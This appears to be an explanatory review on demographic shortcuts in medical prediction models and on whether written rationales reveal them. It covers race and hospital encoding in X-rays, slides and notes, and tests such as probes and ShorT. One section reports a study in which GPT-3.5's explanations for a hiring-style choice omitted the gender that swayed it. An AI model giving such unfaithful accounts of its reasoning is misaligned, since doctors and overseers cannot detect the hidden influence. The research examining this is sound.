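# Can Written Model Rationales Reveal Demographic Shortcuts in Medical Prediction?

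## What are demographic shortcuts and written rationales?

Medical prediction models are computer programs that use a patient's scans, test results or notes to estimate whether the patient has a disease or which treatment would help. Developers build most of them with machine learning. They give a program many past cases with the correct answers, called labels, and the program adjusts its internal settings until its answers match the labels. Nobody specifies which features of a case the program should use, so it may rely on signs of disease that a doctor would recognise, or on something that merely accompanies the disease in those records, such as the hospital that took the scan or the patient's race, sex or age.

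Many newer systems return a written explanation along with the answer. A doctor who wants to know whether a patient's race or sex swayed the answer would naturally look at the explanation first. What the doctor can learn from it depends on what the model did with that information and how the explanation was produced.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has no sound clinical link to the condition. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) describe shortcuts more generally as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under other conditions, as when a network recognises cows on grass but not on a beach. In a toy experiment, they trained a network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons in the other two. The network learned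 to use the corners instead of the shapes, so it did well on new pictures with the same layout but could only guess when the shapes moved. High accuracy on data from the same source therefore does not show that a model has avoided shortcuts.

The clearest medical case is a site shortcut, in which a model relies on the hospital, scanner or ward where the data originated. Such models are usually judged by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, pooled chest X-rays from two hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from one and 1.2% of those from the other, so ranking patients by hospital alone gave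 an AUROC of 0.861. A network trained on the pooled images reached 0.931 on new images from the same two systems but only 0.815 at a third. When the team drew samples in which the first two systems had the same rate of pneumonia, the difference in performance between them and the third disappeared. When the rates differed tenfold, the score rose again at the first two systems but not at the third.

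*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) lists surgeons' ink marks in skin photographs and chest drains in X-rays as other known shortcuts. A chest drain treats a collapsed lung, so a model that relies on the drain to detect the condition finds patients whom doctors have already diagnosed.

A model takes a demographic shortcut when it relies on the patient's race, sex or age to make a prediction. *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases* (2025) trained networks to detect Alzheimer's disease from brain scans, using datasets in which race or sex was deliberately unbalanced, and found that either attribute could become a shortcut. Anyone can see a drain or an ink mark in an image, but a person can hardly tell a patient's race or sex from a brain scan.

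### When sex, age and ancestry belong in the decision

Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder". In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use the word "shortcut" only for correlations with "no real clinical basis". Deciding which correlations those are takes medical judgement as well as data.

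Some uses of demographic information are clearly sound. The World Health Organization (WHO) *Guideline on haemoglobin cutoffs to define anaemia in individuals and populations* (2024) sets the threshold for anaemia at 130 grams of haemoglobin per litre of blood in men and 120 in women who are not pregnant. For young children, the threshold rises with age, from 105 at 6 to 23 months to 115 at 5 to 11 years. A reading of 125 therefore indicates anaemia in a man but not in a woman, so a model that ignored sex would get one of them wrong. But WHO declined to adjust the thresholds for ancestry, ethnicity or race, although studies have reported average haemoglobin about 10 grams per litre lower in Black people than in white people. It judged the evidence insufficient and the adjustment too complex to apply, and advised looking for the genetic, nutritional and social causes of a low reading.

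Ancestry also has a sound use in prescribing the epilepsy drug carbamazepine. The drug can cause a severe and sometimes fatal skin reaction, and in patients of Chinese ancestry the risk is strongly associated with a gene variant called HLA-B\*1502. FDA's *Carbatrol (carbamazepine) Extended-Release Capsules*, the US label for one brand, tells doctors to test patients whose ancestry makes the variant likely. More than 15% of people in Hong Kong and Thailand carry it, but under 1% in Japan and Korea do, so "Asian" would be too broad a category for deciding whom to test. Doctors use ancestry only to choose whom to test, then use the result to help decide whether to prescribe the drug.

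The use of race in kidney-function formulas is disputed. Laboratories estimate how fast the kidneys filter blood (the estimated glomerular filtration rate, or eGFR) from creatinine, a waste product of muscle. Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026), in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, report that a 1999 formula included race on the grounds that Black people have more muscle on average. It raised the estimate by 21% for every Black patient, and later formulas used smaller increases. US doctors may refer a patient for a kidney transplant once the eGFR drops below 20. Under the 1999 formula, a Black patient whose other values gave 18 would have had a reported eGFR of 21.8, which is above that threshold.

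In 2021 a joint task force of two US kidney organisations recommended a formula that leaves out race (National Kidney Foundation, *NKF and ASN Release New Way to Diagnose Kidney Diseases*, 2021). Transplant centres had to adopt it the following year, and later had to correct patients' waiting times. At the centre that Obayemi and colleagues studied, 109 Black patients regained an average of 2.7 years of waiting time.

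The argument for keeping race was that it made the estimates more accurate. Hsu and colleagues, whose work the systematic review *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* covers, found that creatinine formulas became more biased and less accurate without it. Removing race also lowers Black patients' estimates, which can hurt them, for instance if a doctor cuts a chemotherapy dose as a result. *Update on the Assessment of GFR in Patients with Cancer* describes simulations by Casal and colleagues in which the race term changed the recommendation for up to 18% of 340 Black trial participants, depending on the drug. Using another blood marker, cystatin C, avoids much of the dispute, because race had no bearing on the accuracy of formulas based on it. This suggests that race was a proxy for something unmeasured in the creatinine formula.

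Doctors could have this argument because the formula had a printed term for race, whereas a neural network that made the same adjustment would have no such term to read.

### Encoding, use and unequal error

People often confuse three properties of a model: encoding, use and subgroup gaps. A model encodes an attribute if its internal representation, the set of numbers it computes from the input on the way to an answer, contains information about that attribute. Researchers test for encoding with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the attribute from those numbers. A model uses an attribute if the attribute influences its prediction. A subgroup gap is a difference in error rate or accuracy between patient groups.

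A model's false-negative rate is the share of sick patients it misses. If it misses 28 of 100 sick patients in one group and 20 of 100 in another, the gap is 8 percentage points. Chance could easily produce that gap with so few patients, but would be unlikely to with 1,000 sick patients in each group. The false-positive rate is the share of healthy patients the model flags as sick. A model satisfies equalised odds when both rates are the same in every group. Which mistake does more harm depends on the label. For a model that marks scans as "no finding", Yang and colleagues track false positives, because a false positive there is a sick patient declared healthy.

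AUROC may not reveal a gap of this kind. A model can rank sick patients above healthy ones equally well within each group and still miss more sick patients in one group if its scores for that group are all too low and the same cut-off applies to everyone.

Encoding a patient's sex, using it and having a gap are separate properties, as an invented example shows. A program checks X-rays for fluid around the lungs in 100 sick and 100 healthy patients of each sex. It computes how cloudy the base of the lungs looks and the outline of any breast tissue. A probe can recover the patient's sex from the outline, so the program encodes sex, but it doesn't use sex because only the cloudiness affects its answer. It misses 20 of the 100 sick men and 20 of the 100 sick women, so it has no gap.

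A program can also miss more sick women than sick men without encoding or using sex. Suppose the outline is removed and the program sees only whether an image is cloudy, which is a less reliable sign of disease in women. Cloudiness appears in 80 of the 100 sick men and 20 of the 100 healthy men, and in 72 of the 100 sick women and 28 of the 100 healthy women. The program therefore misses 20 sick men and 28 sick women. It cannot infer sex from cloudiness, its only input, because 100 of the 200 men and 100 of the 200 women have cloudy images.

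Or suppose that breast tissue lowers every woman's cloudiness score by the same amount, sick or healthy, and that the program detects the outline and adds that amount back. Erasing the outline from a borderline scan changes the answer, so the program does use sex. Its error rates are still equal for women and men, and without the correction it would miss more women than men. The only impossible combination is using sex without encoding it, because information that never reaches the program cannot affect its output.

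Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021) made the same point about a common test in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*. Networks can recognise a patient's race from a chest X-ray, and earlier researchers had checked whether disease models pick it up by freezing a trained model and fitting a new final layer to predict race. If the new layer succeeds, the model encodes race, but it may not use race to predict disease. Glocker and colleagues give the example of a network that sorts objects by colour. A new final layer may sort the same objects perfectly by shape, using the same internal features, although shape plays no part in the colour decision. They call a positive result necessary but not sufficient for concluding that a model uses the encoded information.

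A gap between groups also doesn't establish that a model uses demographic information. In one of the team's two X-ray collections, Black patients were on average five to eight years younger than the other patients, and 33% of their scans showed fluid around the lungs, compared with 41–42% for white and Asian patients. When the team resampled the test data to even out such differences, part of the gap disappeared.

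### Which systems write reasons

A rationale is any text in which a model gives reasons for its answer. Many medical models never write one. An image classifier, for example, takes a scan and returns only scores. The networks that Glocker and colleagues studied return 14 numbers between 0 and 1, one for each condition. Anyone who suspects a shortcut in such a model has to examine its internal numbers, test it on altered inputs or compute a map of the pixels that most affected its scores.

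A language model takes text, such as a case history, and produces text piece by piece. Its written rationales include reasoning traces and later justifications. A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is step-by-step working that the model writes before its answer, and the answer can build on it. A later justification is an explanation written after the answer, so it cannot have shaped that answer. A model told to reply only "yes" or "no" gives no rationale.

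Some models take both images and text as input and respond in text. They can write either kind of rationale about a scan, whereas classifiers used for the same task produced only scores.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

A rationale can be plausible, meaning that it sounds right, without being faithful, meaning that it correctly reports what influenced the answer. For example, in *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, which of two candidates was better qualified as a nurse: a 54-year-old man who was intelligent and compassionate, or a 26-year-old woman who enjoyed helping people and solved problems well. Across 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. The researchers then swapped only the candidates' genders. If age and skills had driven the choice, the model should still have favored the 26-year-old, now a man. Instead, it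 chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited traits or skills in more than four-fifths of cases and age in most, but never gender.

Each explanation looks reasonable on its own. One credits the younger candidate's problem-solving, and another credits the older candidate's experience. A reader can detect the influence of gender only by comparing the two versions, which someone who sees a single answer cannot do.

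A rationale that omits an influential factor misleads readers because they tend to assume it lists everything that mattered. Matton and colleagues observe that explanations "imply by omission" that the remaining details had no influence. A doctor who reads that a recommendation rests on blood pressure and a scan will check both, but has no prompt to ask whether the patient's race also played a part.

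Verbalising a factor here means citing it as a reason for the answer. A rationale that opens with "a 60-year-old Black woman with chest pain" has not done this by that phrase alone, because the phrase only repeats the input. A faithful rationale can still give a poor reason. If a model applied the old kidney adjustment and cited the patient's race as its reason, its rationale would be faithful, but many doctors would object to the reasoning. A model that applied the correct anaemia threshold for a woman but left her sex out of its reasons would give an unfaithful rationale for a correct answer.

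Measuring faithfulness in general requires some formal methods, but measuring it for demographic shortcuts mainly requires an experiment. Researchers change only the patient's race, sex or age in a case and check whether the model's answer changes more often than it does when they run the same case twice. When the attribute does change the answer, they check whether the rationale gives it as a reason.

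## How do medical models pick up race, sex and hospital?

Researchers have recovered patients' race, sex, age and hospital from scans, tissue slides and nursing notes, often through patterns that doctors don't look for or can't see. X-ray classifiers don't receive the patient's race as an input, and most radiologists had assumed that X-rays didn't show it.

### Measuring what a model encodes

To fit a linear probe, researchers freeze the weights of a trained disease model and remove its last layer, which produces the disease scores. The remaining layers convert each X-ray into a list of numbers, the model's internal representation (1,024 numbers in DenseNet-121, a network common in this research).

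Next, they train a new last layer to predict race from those numbers. For each racial group, the new layer multiplies every number by a weight and adds up the results, then predicts the group with the highest total. Only these weights can change, so the probe cannot use signs of race in the X-ray that the frozen network discarded. Finally, the researchers test the probe on patients whose images they did not use in training.

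In *Reading Race*, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) ran this test on a disease model trained with MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays from a Boston hospital. The probe identified Black patients with an AUROC of 0.86, white patients with 0.84 and Asian patients with 0.80, although the disease model had never received race labels.

General-purpose image features evidently carry enough information to distinguish patients by race and sex, so a high probe score does not mean that a network learned about race from its medical training. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) probed six networks, four of them trained only on everyday pictures, using the same Boston collection. The probes separated Black from white patients with AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.90, and women from men with an average AUROC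 of 0.94.

The information can also be present when the score is low. Kim and colleagues subtracted the part of the representations that a linear model could predict from sex or race, but a small nonlinear network could still recover sex with an AUROC of 0.97 and race with an AUROC of 0.91.

### The search for race in X-rays

*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022), first released as the preprint *Reading Race*, made this a field of research. Most of its experiments trained networks to predict race directly, which tests whether images contain information about race, not whether a disease model retains it. The study used nine datasets of X-rays, CT scans and mammograms, with patients' self-reported race. On chest X-rays, the networks identified Black patients with AUROCs of 0.94 to 0.99. The scores stayed between 0.96 and 0.98 on images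 from hospitals that had supplied no training data. On chest CT, the AUROC was 0.96, falling to 0.87 and 0.90 on two outside datasets, and on mammograms it was 0.81.

To find the source of the signal, the team then tested how well other patient data predicted race without the image. Body-mass index alone gave an AUROC of 0.55. The diseases recorded for each X-ray gave at most 0.61, and the networks still recognised race in X-rays with no disease finding. Age, sex, disease and body size together reached 0.65, compared with more than 0.95 for the images. Black patients have denser bones on average, so the team also dimmed the brightest parts of each X-ray, where bone appears. The AUROC for Black patients stayed at 0.96 in the Boston collection, though some bone may have remained visible.

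One control made a large difference. A network trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases scored only 0.75. Disease patterns may matter more than the other controls suggest, but balancing the data may also have left fewer images to learn from. Gichoya and colleagues concede that many weak cues together could explain part of the result.

Degrading the images did not isolate the signal either. The team filtered out either the fine detail or the broad shapes and trained new networks on what remained. Without fine detail, performance fell sharply only when the images were very blurry. Without broad shapes, the networks could still identify race in images that the team's radiologists did not recognise as X-rays. The networks kept an AUROC above 0.95 on images shrunk to 160 by 160 pixels and did better than chance even on images of 4 by 4 pixels. Blur reduced performance more when the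 team trained on sharp images and blurred only the test images, with the AUROC falling to between 0.64 and 0.72.

The signal for race had no clear location in the X-rays. Banerjee and colleagues divided each image into nine squares and trained networks to tell white patients from all others. Blacking out any one square left the AUROC at 0.90 or 0.91. With only one square visible, the AUROC was 0.87 or 0.88 for squares in the top row and 0.60 to 0.75 for those in the bottom row. They also covered the regions that an attribution map had highlighted as important for race. The AUROC fell to as low as 0.67 but remained above chance.

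Gichoya and colleagues describe a widespread but tacit belief among radiologists that identifying race from a scan is almost impossible. The article's main text reports no experiment in which radiologists tried, so its evidence that networks can identify race is much stronger than its evidence that radiologists cannot.

It is easier to explain how models identify sex than race, because sex has visible anatomical signs, such as breast tissue. In *Drop the shortcuts*, Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024) rotated, stretched, shrank and warped chest X-rays before training networks on them. The cues to race were evidently more fragile, since the AUROC for identifying Black patients fell from 0.954 to 0.826, while the AUROC for sex fell only from 0.992 to 0.986.

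### Partial explanations since 2022

Later researchers have identified some of the cues. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) used generated X-rays in which a single feature became stronger or weaker, and an expert panel described what had changed. In images that a classifier rated as more likely to show a Black patient, the bones stood out more, the collarbones sat lower relative to the tops of the lungs, and the upper lungs looked smaller. The panel cautioned that social differences, such as unequal diagnosis of lung disease, could explain some of the findings.

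Other cues come from the way staff take the image. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Lotter as showing that recording settings, including the patient's position, contribute heavily to race recognition. Staff usually take X-rays from back to front when patients can stand, and often take them from front to back with a portable machine when patients are too ill to stand. If the proportion of X-rays taken from each direction differs by race, a model can use the direction as a clue to the patient's race.

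But the view alone is a weak clue to race. In the data behind *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, 75.9% of white patients' images were front-to-back views, compared with 68.9% of Black patients' images. Predicting race from that difference alone would give an AUROC of about 0.54. The view must therefore combine with other settings or with anatomy to produce the scores that Gichoya's team reported.

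Brightness may be one of those other cues. According to Sutariya and Petersen, Burns and colleagues could identify race from an X-ray's greyscale histogram, a count of how many pixels have each shade of grey. A histogram does not preserve shapes such as bones or lungs. Body tissue and machine settings both affect brightness, so the result does not show whether the signal is biological.

Two other sources put more weight on non-biological differences. *RadDiff* (2026) presents a tool that describes in words how two sets of X-rays differ. After comparing images of white and Asian patients, it attributes race prediction largely to non-biological factors. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* tested networks on ultrasound videos of the heart. They predicted age and sex accurately, including at other institutions, but their race predictions were less accurate and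 transferred poorly. The experiments suggested that the networks were inferring race from other characteristics that differ between racial groups. This qualifies the 2022 result, since race is not equally predictable from every type of image.

Sutariya and Petersen tested whether simple changes to the image would remove the race signal. They trained disease models on the Boston collection, froze them and fitted a race classifier to each, then tested the models on X-rays from Boston and from Stanford. Lung masking blacks out everything beyond the lungs and a margin around them. Lung cropping keeps the whole rectangle that contains the lungs. Contrast equalisation evens out the contrast in small tiles across the image. The table gives the average AUROC over five training runs.

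| Image preparation | Race, Boston | Race, Stanford | Disease, Boston | Disease, Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.764 | 0.742 |
| Lung masking | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.759 | 0.696 |
| Lung cropping | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.763 | 0.738 |
| Contrast equalisation | 0.642 | 0.624 | 0.765 | 0.738 |

Cropping reduced race recognition in the Stanford images and hardly worsened the disease predictions. Masking reduced race recognition further but made the predictions clearly worse, perhaps because the mask removes useful context and adds artificial edges. None of the three methods had much effect on race recognition in Boston, so the evidence for cropping comes only from the Stanford images.

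Even without these changes, the race score was 0.639, far below the 0.80 to 0.86 in *Reading Race*. Sutariya and Petersen used only frontal X-rays, kept one per patient, and rotated and flipped the training images. They describe these choices as good practice that reduces the risk of bias. They also balanced the test sample by race and disease and added Hispanic patients as a fourth group, so the scores are not directly comparable. Still, how much information about race a disease model encodes seems to depend partly on how its developers select and prepare the images.

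### Recognising the hospital

Hospitals are even easier to recognise than race. Zech and colleagues, whose pneumonia model lost accuracy at a third hospital, also trained a network to identify where an X-ray came from. It was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 images from the National Institutes of Health and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Networks could also identify which department within Mount Sinai had taken an image. Some clues were easy to see, such as the markers technicians use to label left and right, but many other regions of the image also indicated the hospital.

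Models can also identify the hospital from tissue slides. Laboratories preserve tumour samples in different ways, stain them for different lengths of time and scan them on different machines. In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) studied slides from more than 3,000 patients in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection to which many hospitals contributed. Networks identified the contributing hospital with average AUROCs from 0.964 to 0.998, depending on the cancer. Standardising the slides' colours lowered the averages, but they stayed above 0.85. A network given only clinical facts about the patients and their tumours averaged 0.623, so differences between the hospitals' patients explain little of the result.

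*Biased data, biased AI* extended the test to 8,579 slides from more than 140 institutions. Features from a network trained on non-medical pictures identified the right institution for 70% of slides. Features from a network with the same structure, but trained to classify cancers in this collection, identified it for more than 86%.

### When hospital and race overlap

Hospitals serve different populations, so a model that recognises the hospital can predict race without detecting anything about the patient. Suppose that hospital A has 700 Black and 300 white patients, and hospital B has 100 Black and 900 white patients. A model that recognises only the hospital rates everyone at A as more likely to be Black than anyone at B. Of the 800 Black patients, 87.5% are at A, compared with 25% of the 1,200 white patients, so the model's AUROC is 0.81. Within either hospital, all patients get the same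 score, so the AUROC is 0.5, which is no better than chance.

Howard and colleagues found this pattern in real data when they trained networks to predict genetic ancestry from breast cancer slides. The AUROC was 0.798 when slides from the same hospital appeared in both the training and the test data. When they kept each hospital's slides entirely in one or the other, it fell to 0.507, no better than guessing. For one type of lung cancer, it fell from 0.789 to 0.504. The networks' predictions of tumour features such as hormone-receptor status hardly got worse, so a generally harder test does not explain the drop.

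The University of Chicago was the only hospital whose breast cancer patients were mostly of African ancestry. If a network had learned to associate Chicago's staining with African ancestry, it should misclassify Chicago's patients of European ancestry. Howard and colleagues found more such errors when the training data included other Chicago slides, though only three of the 20 Chicago patients in this comparison had European ancestry.

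Hospital recognition may not explain all race recognition. In colorectal cancer, the ancestry score fell only from 0.883 to 0.795 after the same separation. Gichoya's chest X-ray networks recognized race at new hospitals, and also when the team trained them on images from a single hospital location or type of equipment. But a single hospital can treat groups differently, for example by X-raying more patients from one group in bed, and the same differences may exist at other hospitals.

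Chest X-rays may also contain information about a patient's insurance. In *Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types*, Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2025) trained networks to tell whether US patients under 65 had public or private insurance, using only X-rays with no disease finding. The best AUROCs were 0.67 in the Boston collection and 0.68 in the Stanford one, while age, race and sex together gave at most 0.59. A network trained only on white patients also reached 0.67. Chen and colleagues suggest that differences in equipment or in how patients move through care could explain the result. Differences in health could also explain it, because many people under 65 with public insurance qualify through disability, and a normal chest X-ray doesn't rule out other illness.

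### Race in clinical notes

Deleting mentions of a patient's race from a written record does not remove the information either. For *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) collected nursing notes on almost 58,000 Black and white patients at two hospitals, in Boston and New York. They deleted words that state race, such as "Black", "African-American" and "Caucasian". From the New York notes, they also deleted area codes, neighbourhoods and hospital names that could reveal it. The best model, which used only counts of individual words, still predicted race with an AUROC of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York. The 42 physicians who were shown redacted notes could not identify race accurately.

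People can inspect the words in clinical notes for clues to race, unlike the texture of an X-ray. Mentions of sickle cell anaemia, asthma and diabetes suggested that a patient was Black, which reflects how common these conditions are among Black patients. Bruising, redness and paleness were associated with white patients, although nurses should record these signs in everyone. Adam and colleagues suspect that staff overlook them on darker skin. Nurses also mentioned husbands more often for white women than for Black women, even among married patients, and more often called Black patients "very difficult" or "very demanding".

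In one example, a language model classified the subject of a short note about a family meeting as Black, then switched to white when the researchers added a sentence containing the words "loving and caring". Deleting the most predictive words would not solve the problem, because the Boston model still performed well above chance without them.

More recently, *Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) reported that models can learn a patient's race or ethnicity without any text, using only vital signs such as heart rate and blood pressure.

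### Signals without a clinical name

A rationale can include a cue only if there are words for it. It could mention breast tissue, prominent bones or low collarbones, because radiologists have words for these. But they have no words for the fine texture that reveals race in an image they can't recognise as an X-ray. If a model relied on that texture to predict pneumonia, a rationale written in the usual vocabulary of a radiology report couldn't describe it. The colour of a stained slide is easy to describe, but pathologists have no reason to list it as a reason for a diagnosis.

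In clinical notes, the cues are ordinary words, so a rationale could repeat them without alerting anyone. Suppose a model recommends a blood test because the nurse recorded bruising. A doctor would accept bruising as a medical reason, and it may be one. But if nurses record bruising less often in Black patients, the word also carries information about race, and the doctor cannot tell from the rationale whether that information affected the recommendation.

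## Do imaging models use this information to predict disease?

Researchers had evidence of unequal errors before they learned that networks can recognise race in X-rays. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* that classifiers were more likely to mislabel sick patients as healthy when those patients were from under-served groups, such as women and Black patients. The two findings suggested that disease models recognise a patient's race or sex and that this affects the diagnosis.

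Researchers have tested that explanation mainly by comparing large numbers of trained models, training models to encode an attribute more or less strongly, and subtracting the attribute from a finished representation. The results support different conclusions, partly because the teams measured different things.

### Comparing thousands of models

Yang and colleagues trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, the Boston collection. They trained one for each combination of four prediction tasks, four demographic attributes (age, sex, race, and sex and race together), six training algorithms, 12 sets of training settings and three random starting points. Some algorithms gave more weight to neglected groups, and others were designed to remove demographic information from the representation.

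The team used a linear probe to measure the models' encoding of demographic information. They then compared two groups, such as Black and white patients or patients aged 18–40 and 80–100, and measured the gap in their false-positive rates for "no finding" or their false-negative rates for diseases.

Networks that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps. The correlation coefficient R is 0 when two quantities have no linear relationship and 1 when they rise together in a straight line. R between encoding strength and gap size was 0.82 for age and "no finding", 0.81 for age and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), 0.71 for race and effusion (fluid around the lungs), and 0.59 for sex and pneumothorax (a collapsed lung).

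Correlations this strong are unlikely to be due to chance, but they don't show that encoding caused the gaps. The networks also differed in their algorithms and settings, which could have affected encoding and fairness separately.

On the Boston images, ordinary training for cardiomegaly left a false-negative gap of 20 percentage points between the youngest and oldest groups. Some of the corrective algorithms closed it with little loss of accuracy. But when the team tested the networks on images from five other collections, those that had been fair in Boston were often unfair. In five of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, networks with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. In three more, smaller gaps in Boston were only weakly associated with smaller gaps elsewhere.

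One network was trained at Stanford to recognise X-rays with no finding, so a false positive meant wrongly clearing a sick patient. Its false-positive rates there were almost equal for women and men. On the Boston images, the rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, so it made this error more often for women than for men.

Across 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and attribute, the networks that encoded the least demographic information had smaller fairness gaps at new hospitals, on average, than the networks that had looked fairest in Boston. This would make sense if networks relied on demographic patterns that hold at one hospital and fail at another. But the networks also differed in other ways, which could explain the smaller gaps.

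### Changing the encoding during training

A stronger test deliberately changes the encoding. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) describes a version called ShorT. It adds a second output to a network that predicts disease. The second output predicts an attribute such as age, and both outputs use the same shared layers.

A network learns through many small corrections to its weights. At each step, the training program computes a gradient, which indicates how to change each weight to reduce the error. In ShorT the shared layers receive one gradient from the disease output and one from the age output, and the program multiplies the age gradient by a chosen number, λ, before adding the two:

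change in shared weights = −(step size) × (disease gradient + λ × age gradient)

If λ is zero, the age output has no effect on the shared layers, and the result is an ordinary disease model. A positive λ makes the shared layers learn features that help predict age. A negative λ reverses the age correction, so the layers tend to lose those features.

Brown and colleagues trained 125 networks, five at each of 25 values of λ. They used a linear probe to measure how strongly each network encoded age, and measured unfairness by how much its error rates varied with age. If unfairness rises and falls with encoding, the network is probably taking a shortcut, but if it stays the same while encoding changes, the encoded information is probably incidental.

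The team first tried the method on effusion, using X-rays from the National Institutes of Health. Patients with effusion were about three years older on average than the others. The rank correlation between age encoding and unfairness, known as Spearman's rho, was 0.224. The team then left out some patients to widen the age difference to 11 years, and the correlation rose to 0.668. When they balanced the ages instead, they found no significant correlation. (The published figures have the opposite sign, because the team measured encoding by the error in predicting age, which falls as encoding rises.)

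This experiment also shows why a probe alone cannot detect a shortcut. Brown and colleagues compared networks that encoded age about equally well, with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years. But performance differed by about 1.6% per decade of patient age in networks trained on balanced data, and by 47% in those trained on skewed data.

To study race, the team used Stanford X-rays from Black and white patients and networks that detect cardiomegaly. Across 123 networks, the correlation between how strongly a network encoded race and how much its error differed between the two groups was 0.469. Some networks were fairer than the ordinary model and just as accurate, so the ordinary model's unfairness was not necessary for its accuracy.

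This is stronger evidence of a demographic shortcut than a correlation among networks that differ in many ways, because the team deliberately changed the encoding. But ShorT does not measure the size of the shortcut. Reducing race information may also remove features correlated with race, such as signs of age or other illness.

The result was less clear for a network that classified skin conditions. Patients with acne were 18.6 years younger on average than the others, the network encoded age strongly, and its performance on acne differed by up to 53% per decade. The correlation between age encoding and unfairness was 0.177, which was not statistically significant. Brown and colleagues concluded that a shortcut was probably not the main cause. But 0.177 is only slightly below the 0.224 they counted as evidence of a shortcut for effusion, so the acne result doesn't rule out a shortcut.

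### Subtracting an attribute from a finished model

Using the six finished networks they had probed for race and sex, Kim and colleagues tested 24 patient attributes, including sex, race, age and 20 medical conditions such as heart failure.

For each attribute, they fitted a linear model that predicts every number in the representation from the attribute, then subtracted those predictions from the representation. They trained a new linear classifier on what remained to detect one of 10 X-ray findings. They used the drop in AUROC, compared with a classifier trained on the original numbers, to measure how much predictions of the finding depend on the attribute.

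If one number in the representation averages 0.4 for women and −0.4 for men, the method subtracts about 0.4 from every woman's value and adds about 0.4 to every man's. Both groups then average roughly zero, so a linear classifier can't use that number to tell women from men. Differences within each group remain, including those due to disease.

The table applies the average losses that Kim and colleagues found to an invented model with an AUROC of 0.850.

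| Attribute removed | Encoding (AUROC) | Average loss in AUROC | Invented model after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | under 0.001 | above 0.849 |
| Race (Black or white) | 0.830 | 0.0015 | 0.8485 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 | 0.832 |

With all its information, the hypothetical model ranks the sick patient above the healthy one in 8,500 of every 10,000 pairs. It would rank 15 fewer pairs correctly if information about race were removed, and 180 fewer if information about heart failure were removed. The networks encoded sex most strongly of the three, but the classifiers hardly relied on it.

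The loss depended mainly on how closely the attribute was associated with the finding. Kim and colleagues measured this association with an odds ratio, which divides the odds of a finding in patients with the attribute by the odds in patients without it. The size of the odds ratio, on a logarithmic scale, explained 50.6% of the variation in losses. Adding the strength of encoding raised this by less than one percentage point. Age was well encoded and closely associated with several findings, and removing it led to a loss of 0.012.

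Subtraction removes only the linear signal, so a small nonlinear network could still recover sex and race afterwards. For example, two features might each average zero in both sexes, but rise and fall together in women and move in opposite directions in men. Subtraction would change neither feature, and their product would still reveal the patient's sex. Kim's linear classifiers couldn't compute this product, but a more complex disease model could.

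The team therefore repeated the test for five attributes with a nonlinear removal method. Sex and race still had the smallest effects, about a fifth as large as the effect of heart failure. However, *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports that thorough nonlinear removal often requires discarding much of the representation, which can make it less useful for the main task. To account for this, Kim and colleagues also removed random directions for comparison.

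### Do the results conflict?

Brown and colleagues found a race shortcut in cardiomegaly models, while Kim and colleagues found that removing race barely affected accuracy. Both findings can be right because the teams studied different kinds of model. Brown's team trained whole networks to predict disease, so every layer could adapt to patterns that helped in the training data. Kim's team trained only a final linear classifier on fixed features, most of them learned from everyday pictures. Kim's team leaves open whether its result would hold if the whole network were trained.

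Kim's test also measures how much accuracy a classifier loses without an attribute, not how much the attribute influences its answers. The team retrained the classifier after each removal, so the new version could use other features to make up for the lost information. The original classifier might have relied on race even though the retrained one was just as accurate without it.

A model can even use an attribute openly without any change in AUROC within each group. Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Marginalisation*, built such a model by raising an effusion classifier's score for every female patient by a fixed amount, which kept the order of patients within each sex the same. An adjustment that multiplied every woman's predicted odds of effusion by about 2.7 also barely changed the model's average prediction error on the original images, from 0.444 to 0.443. It would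 still change the diagnosis of any woman whose score it pushed over the threshold.

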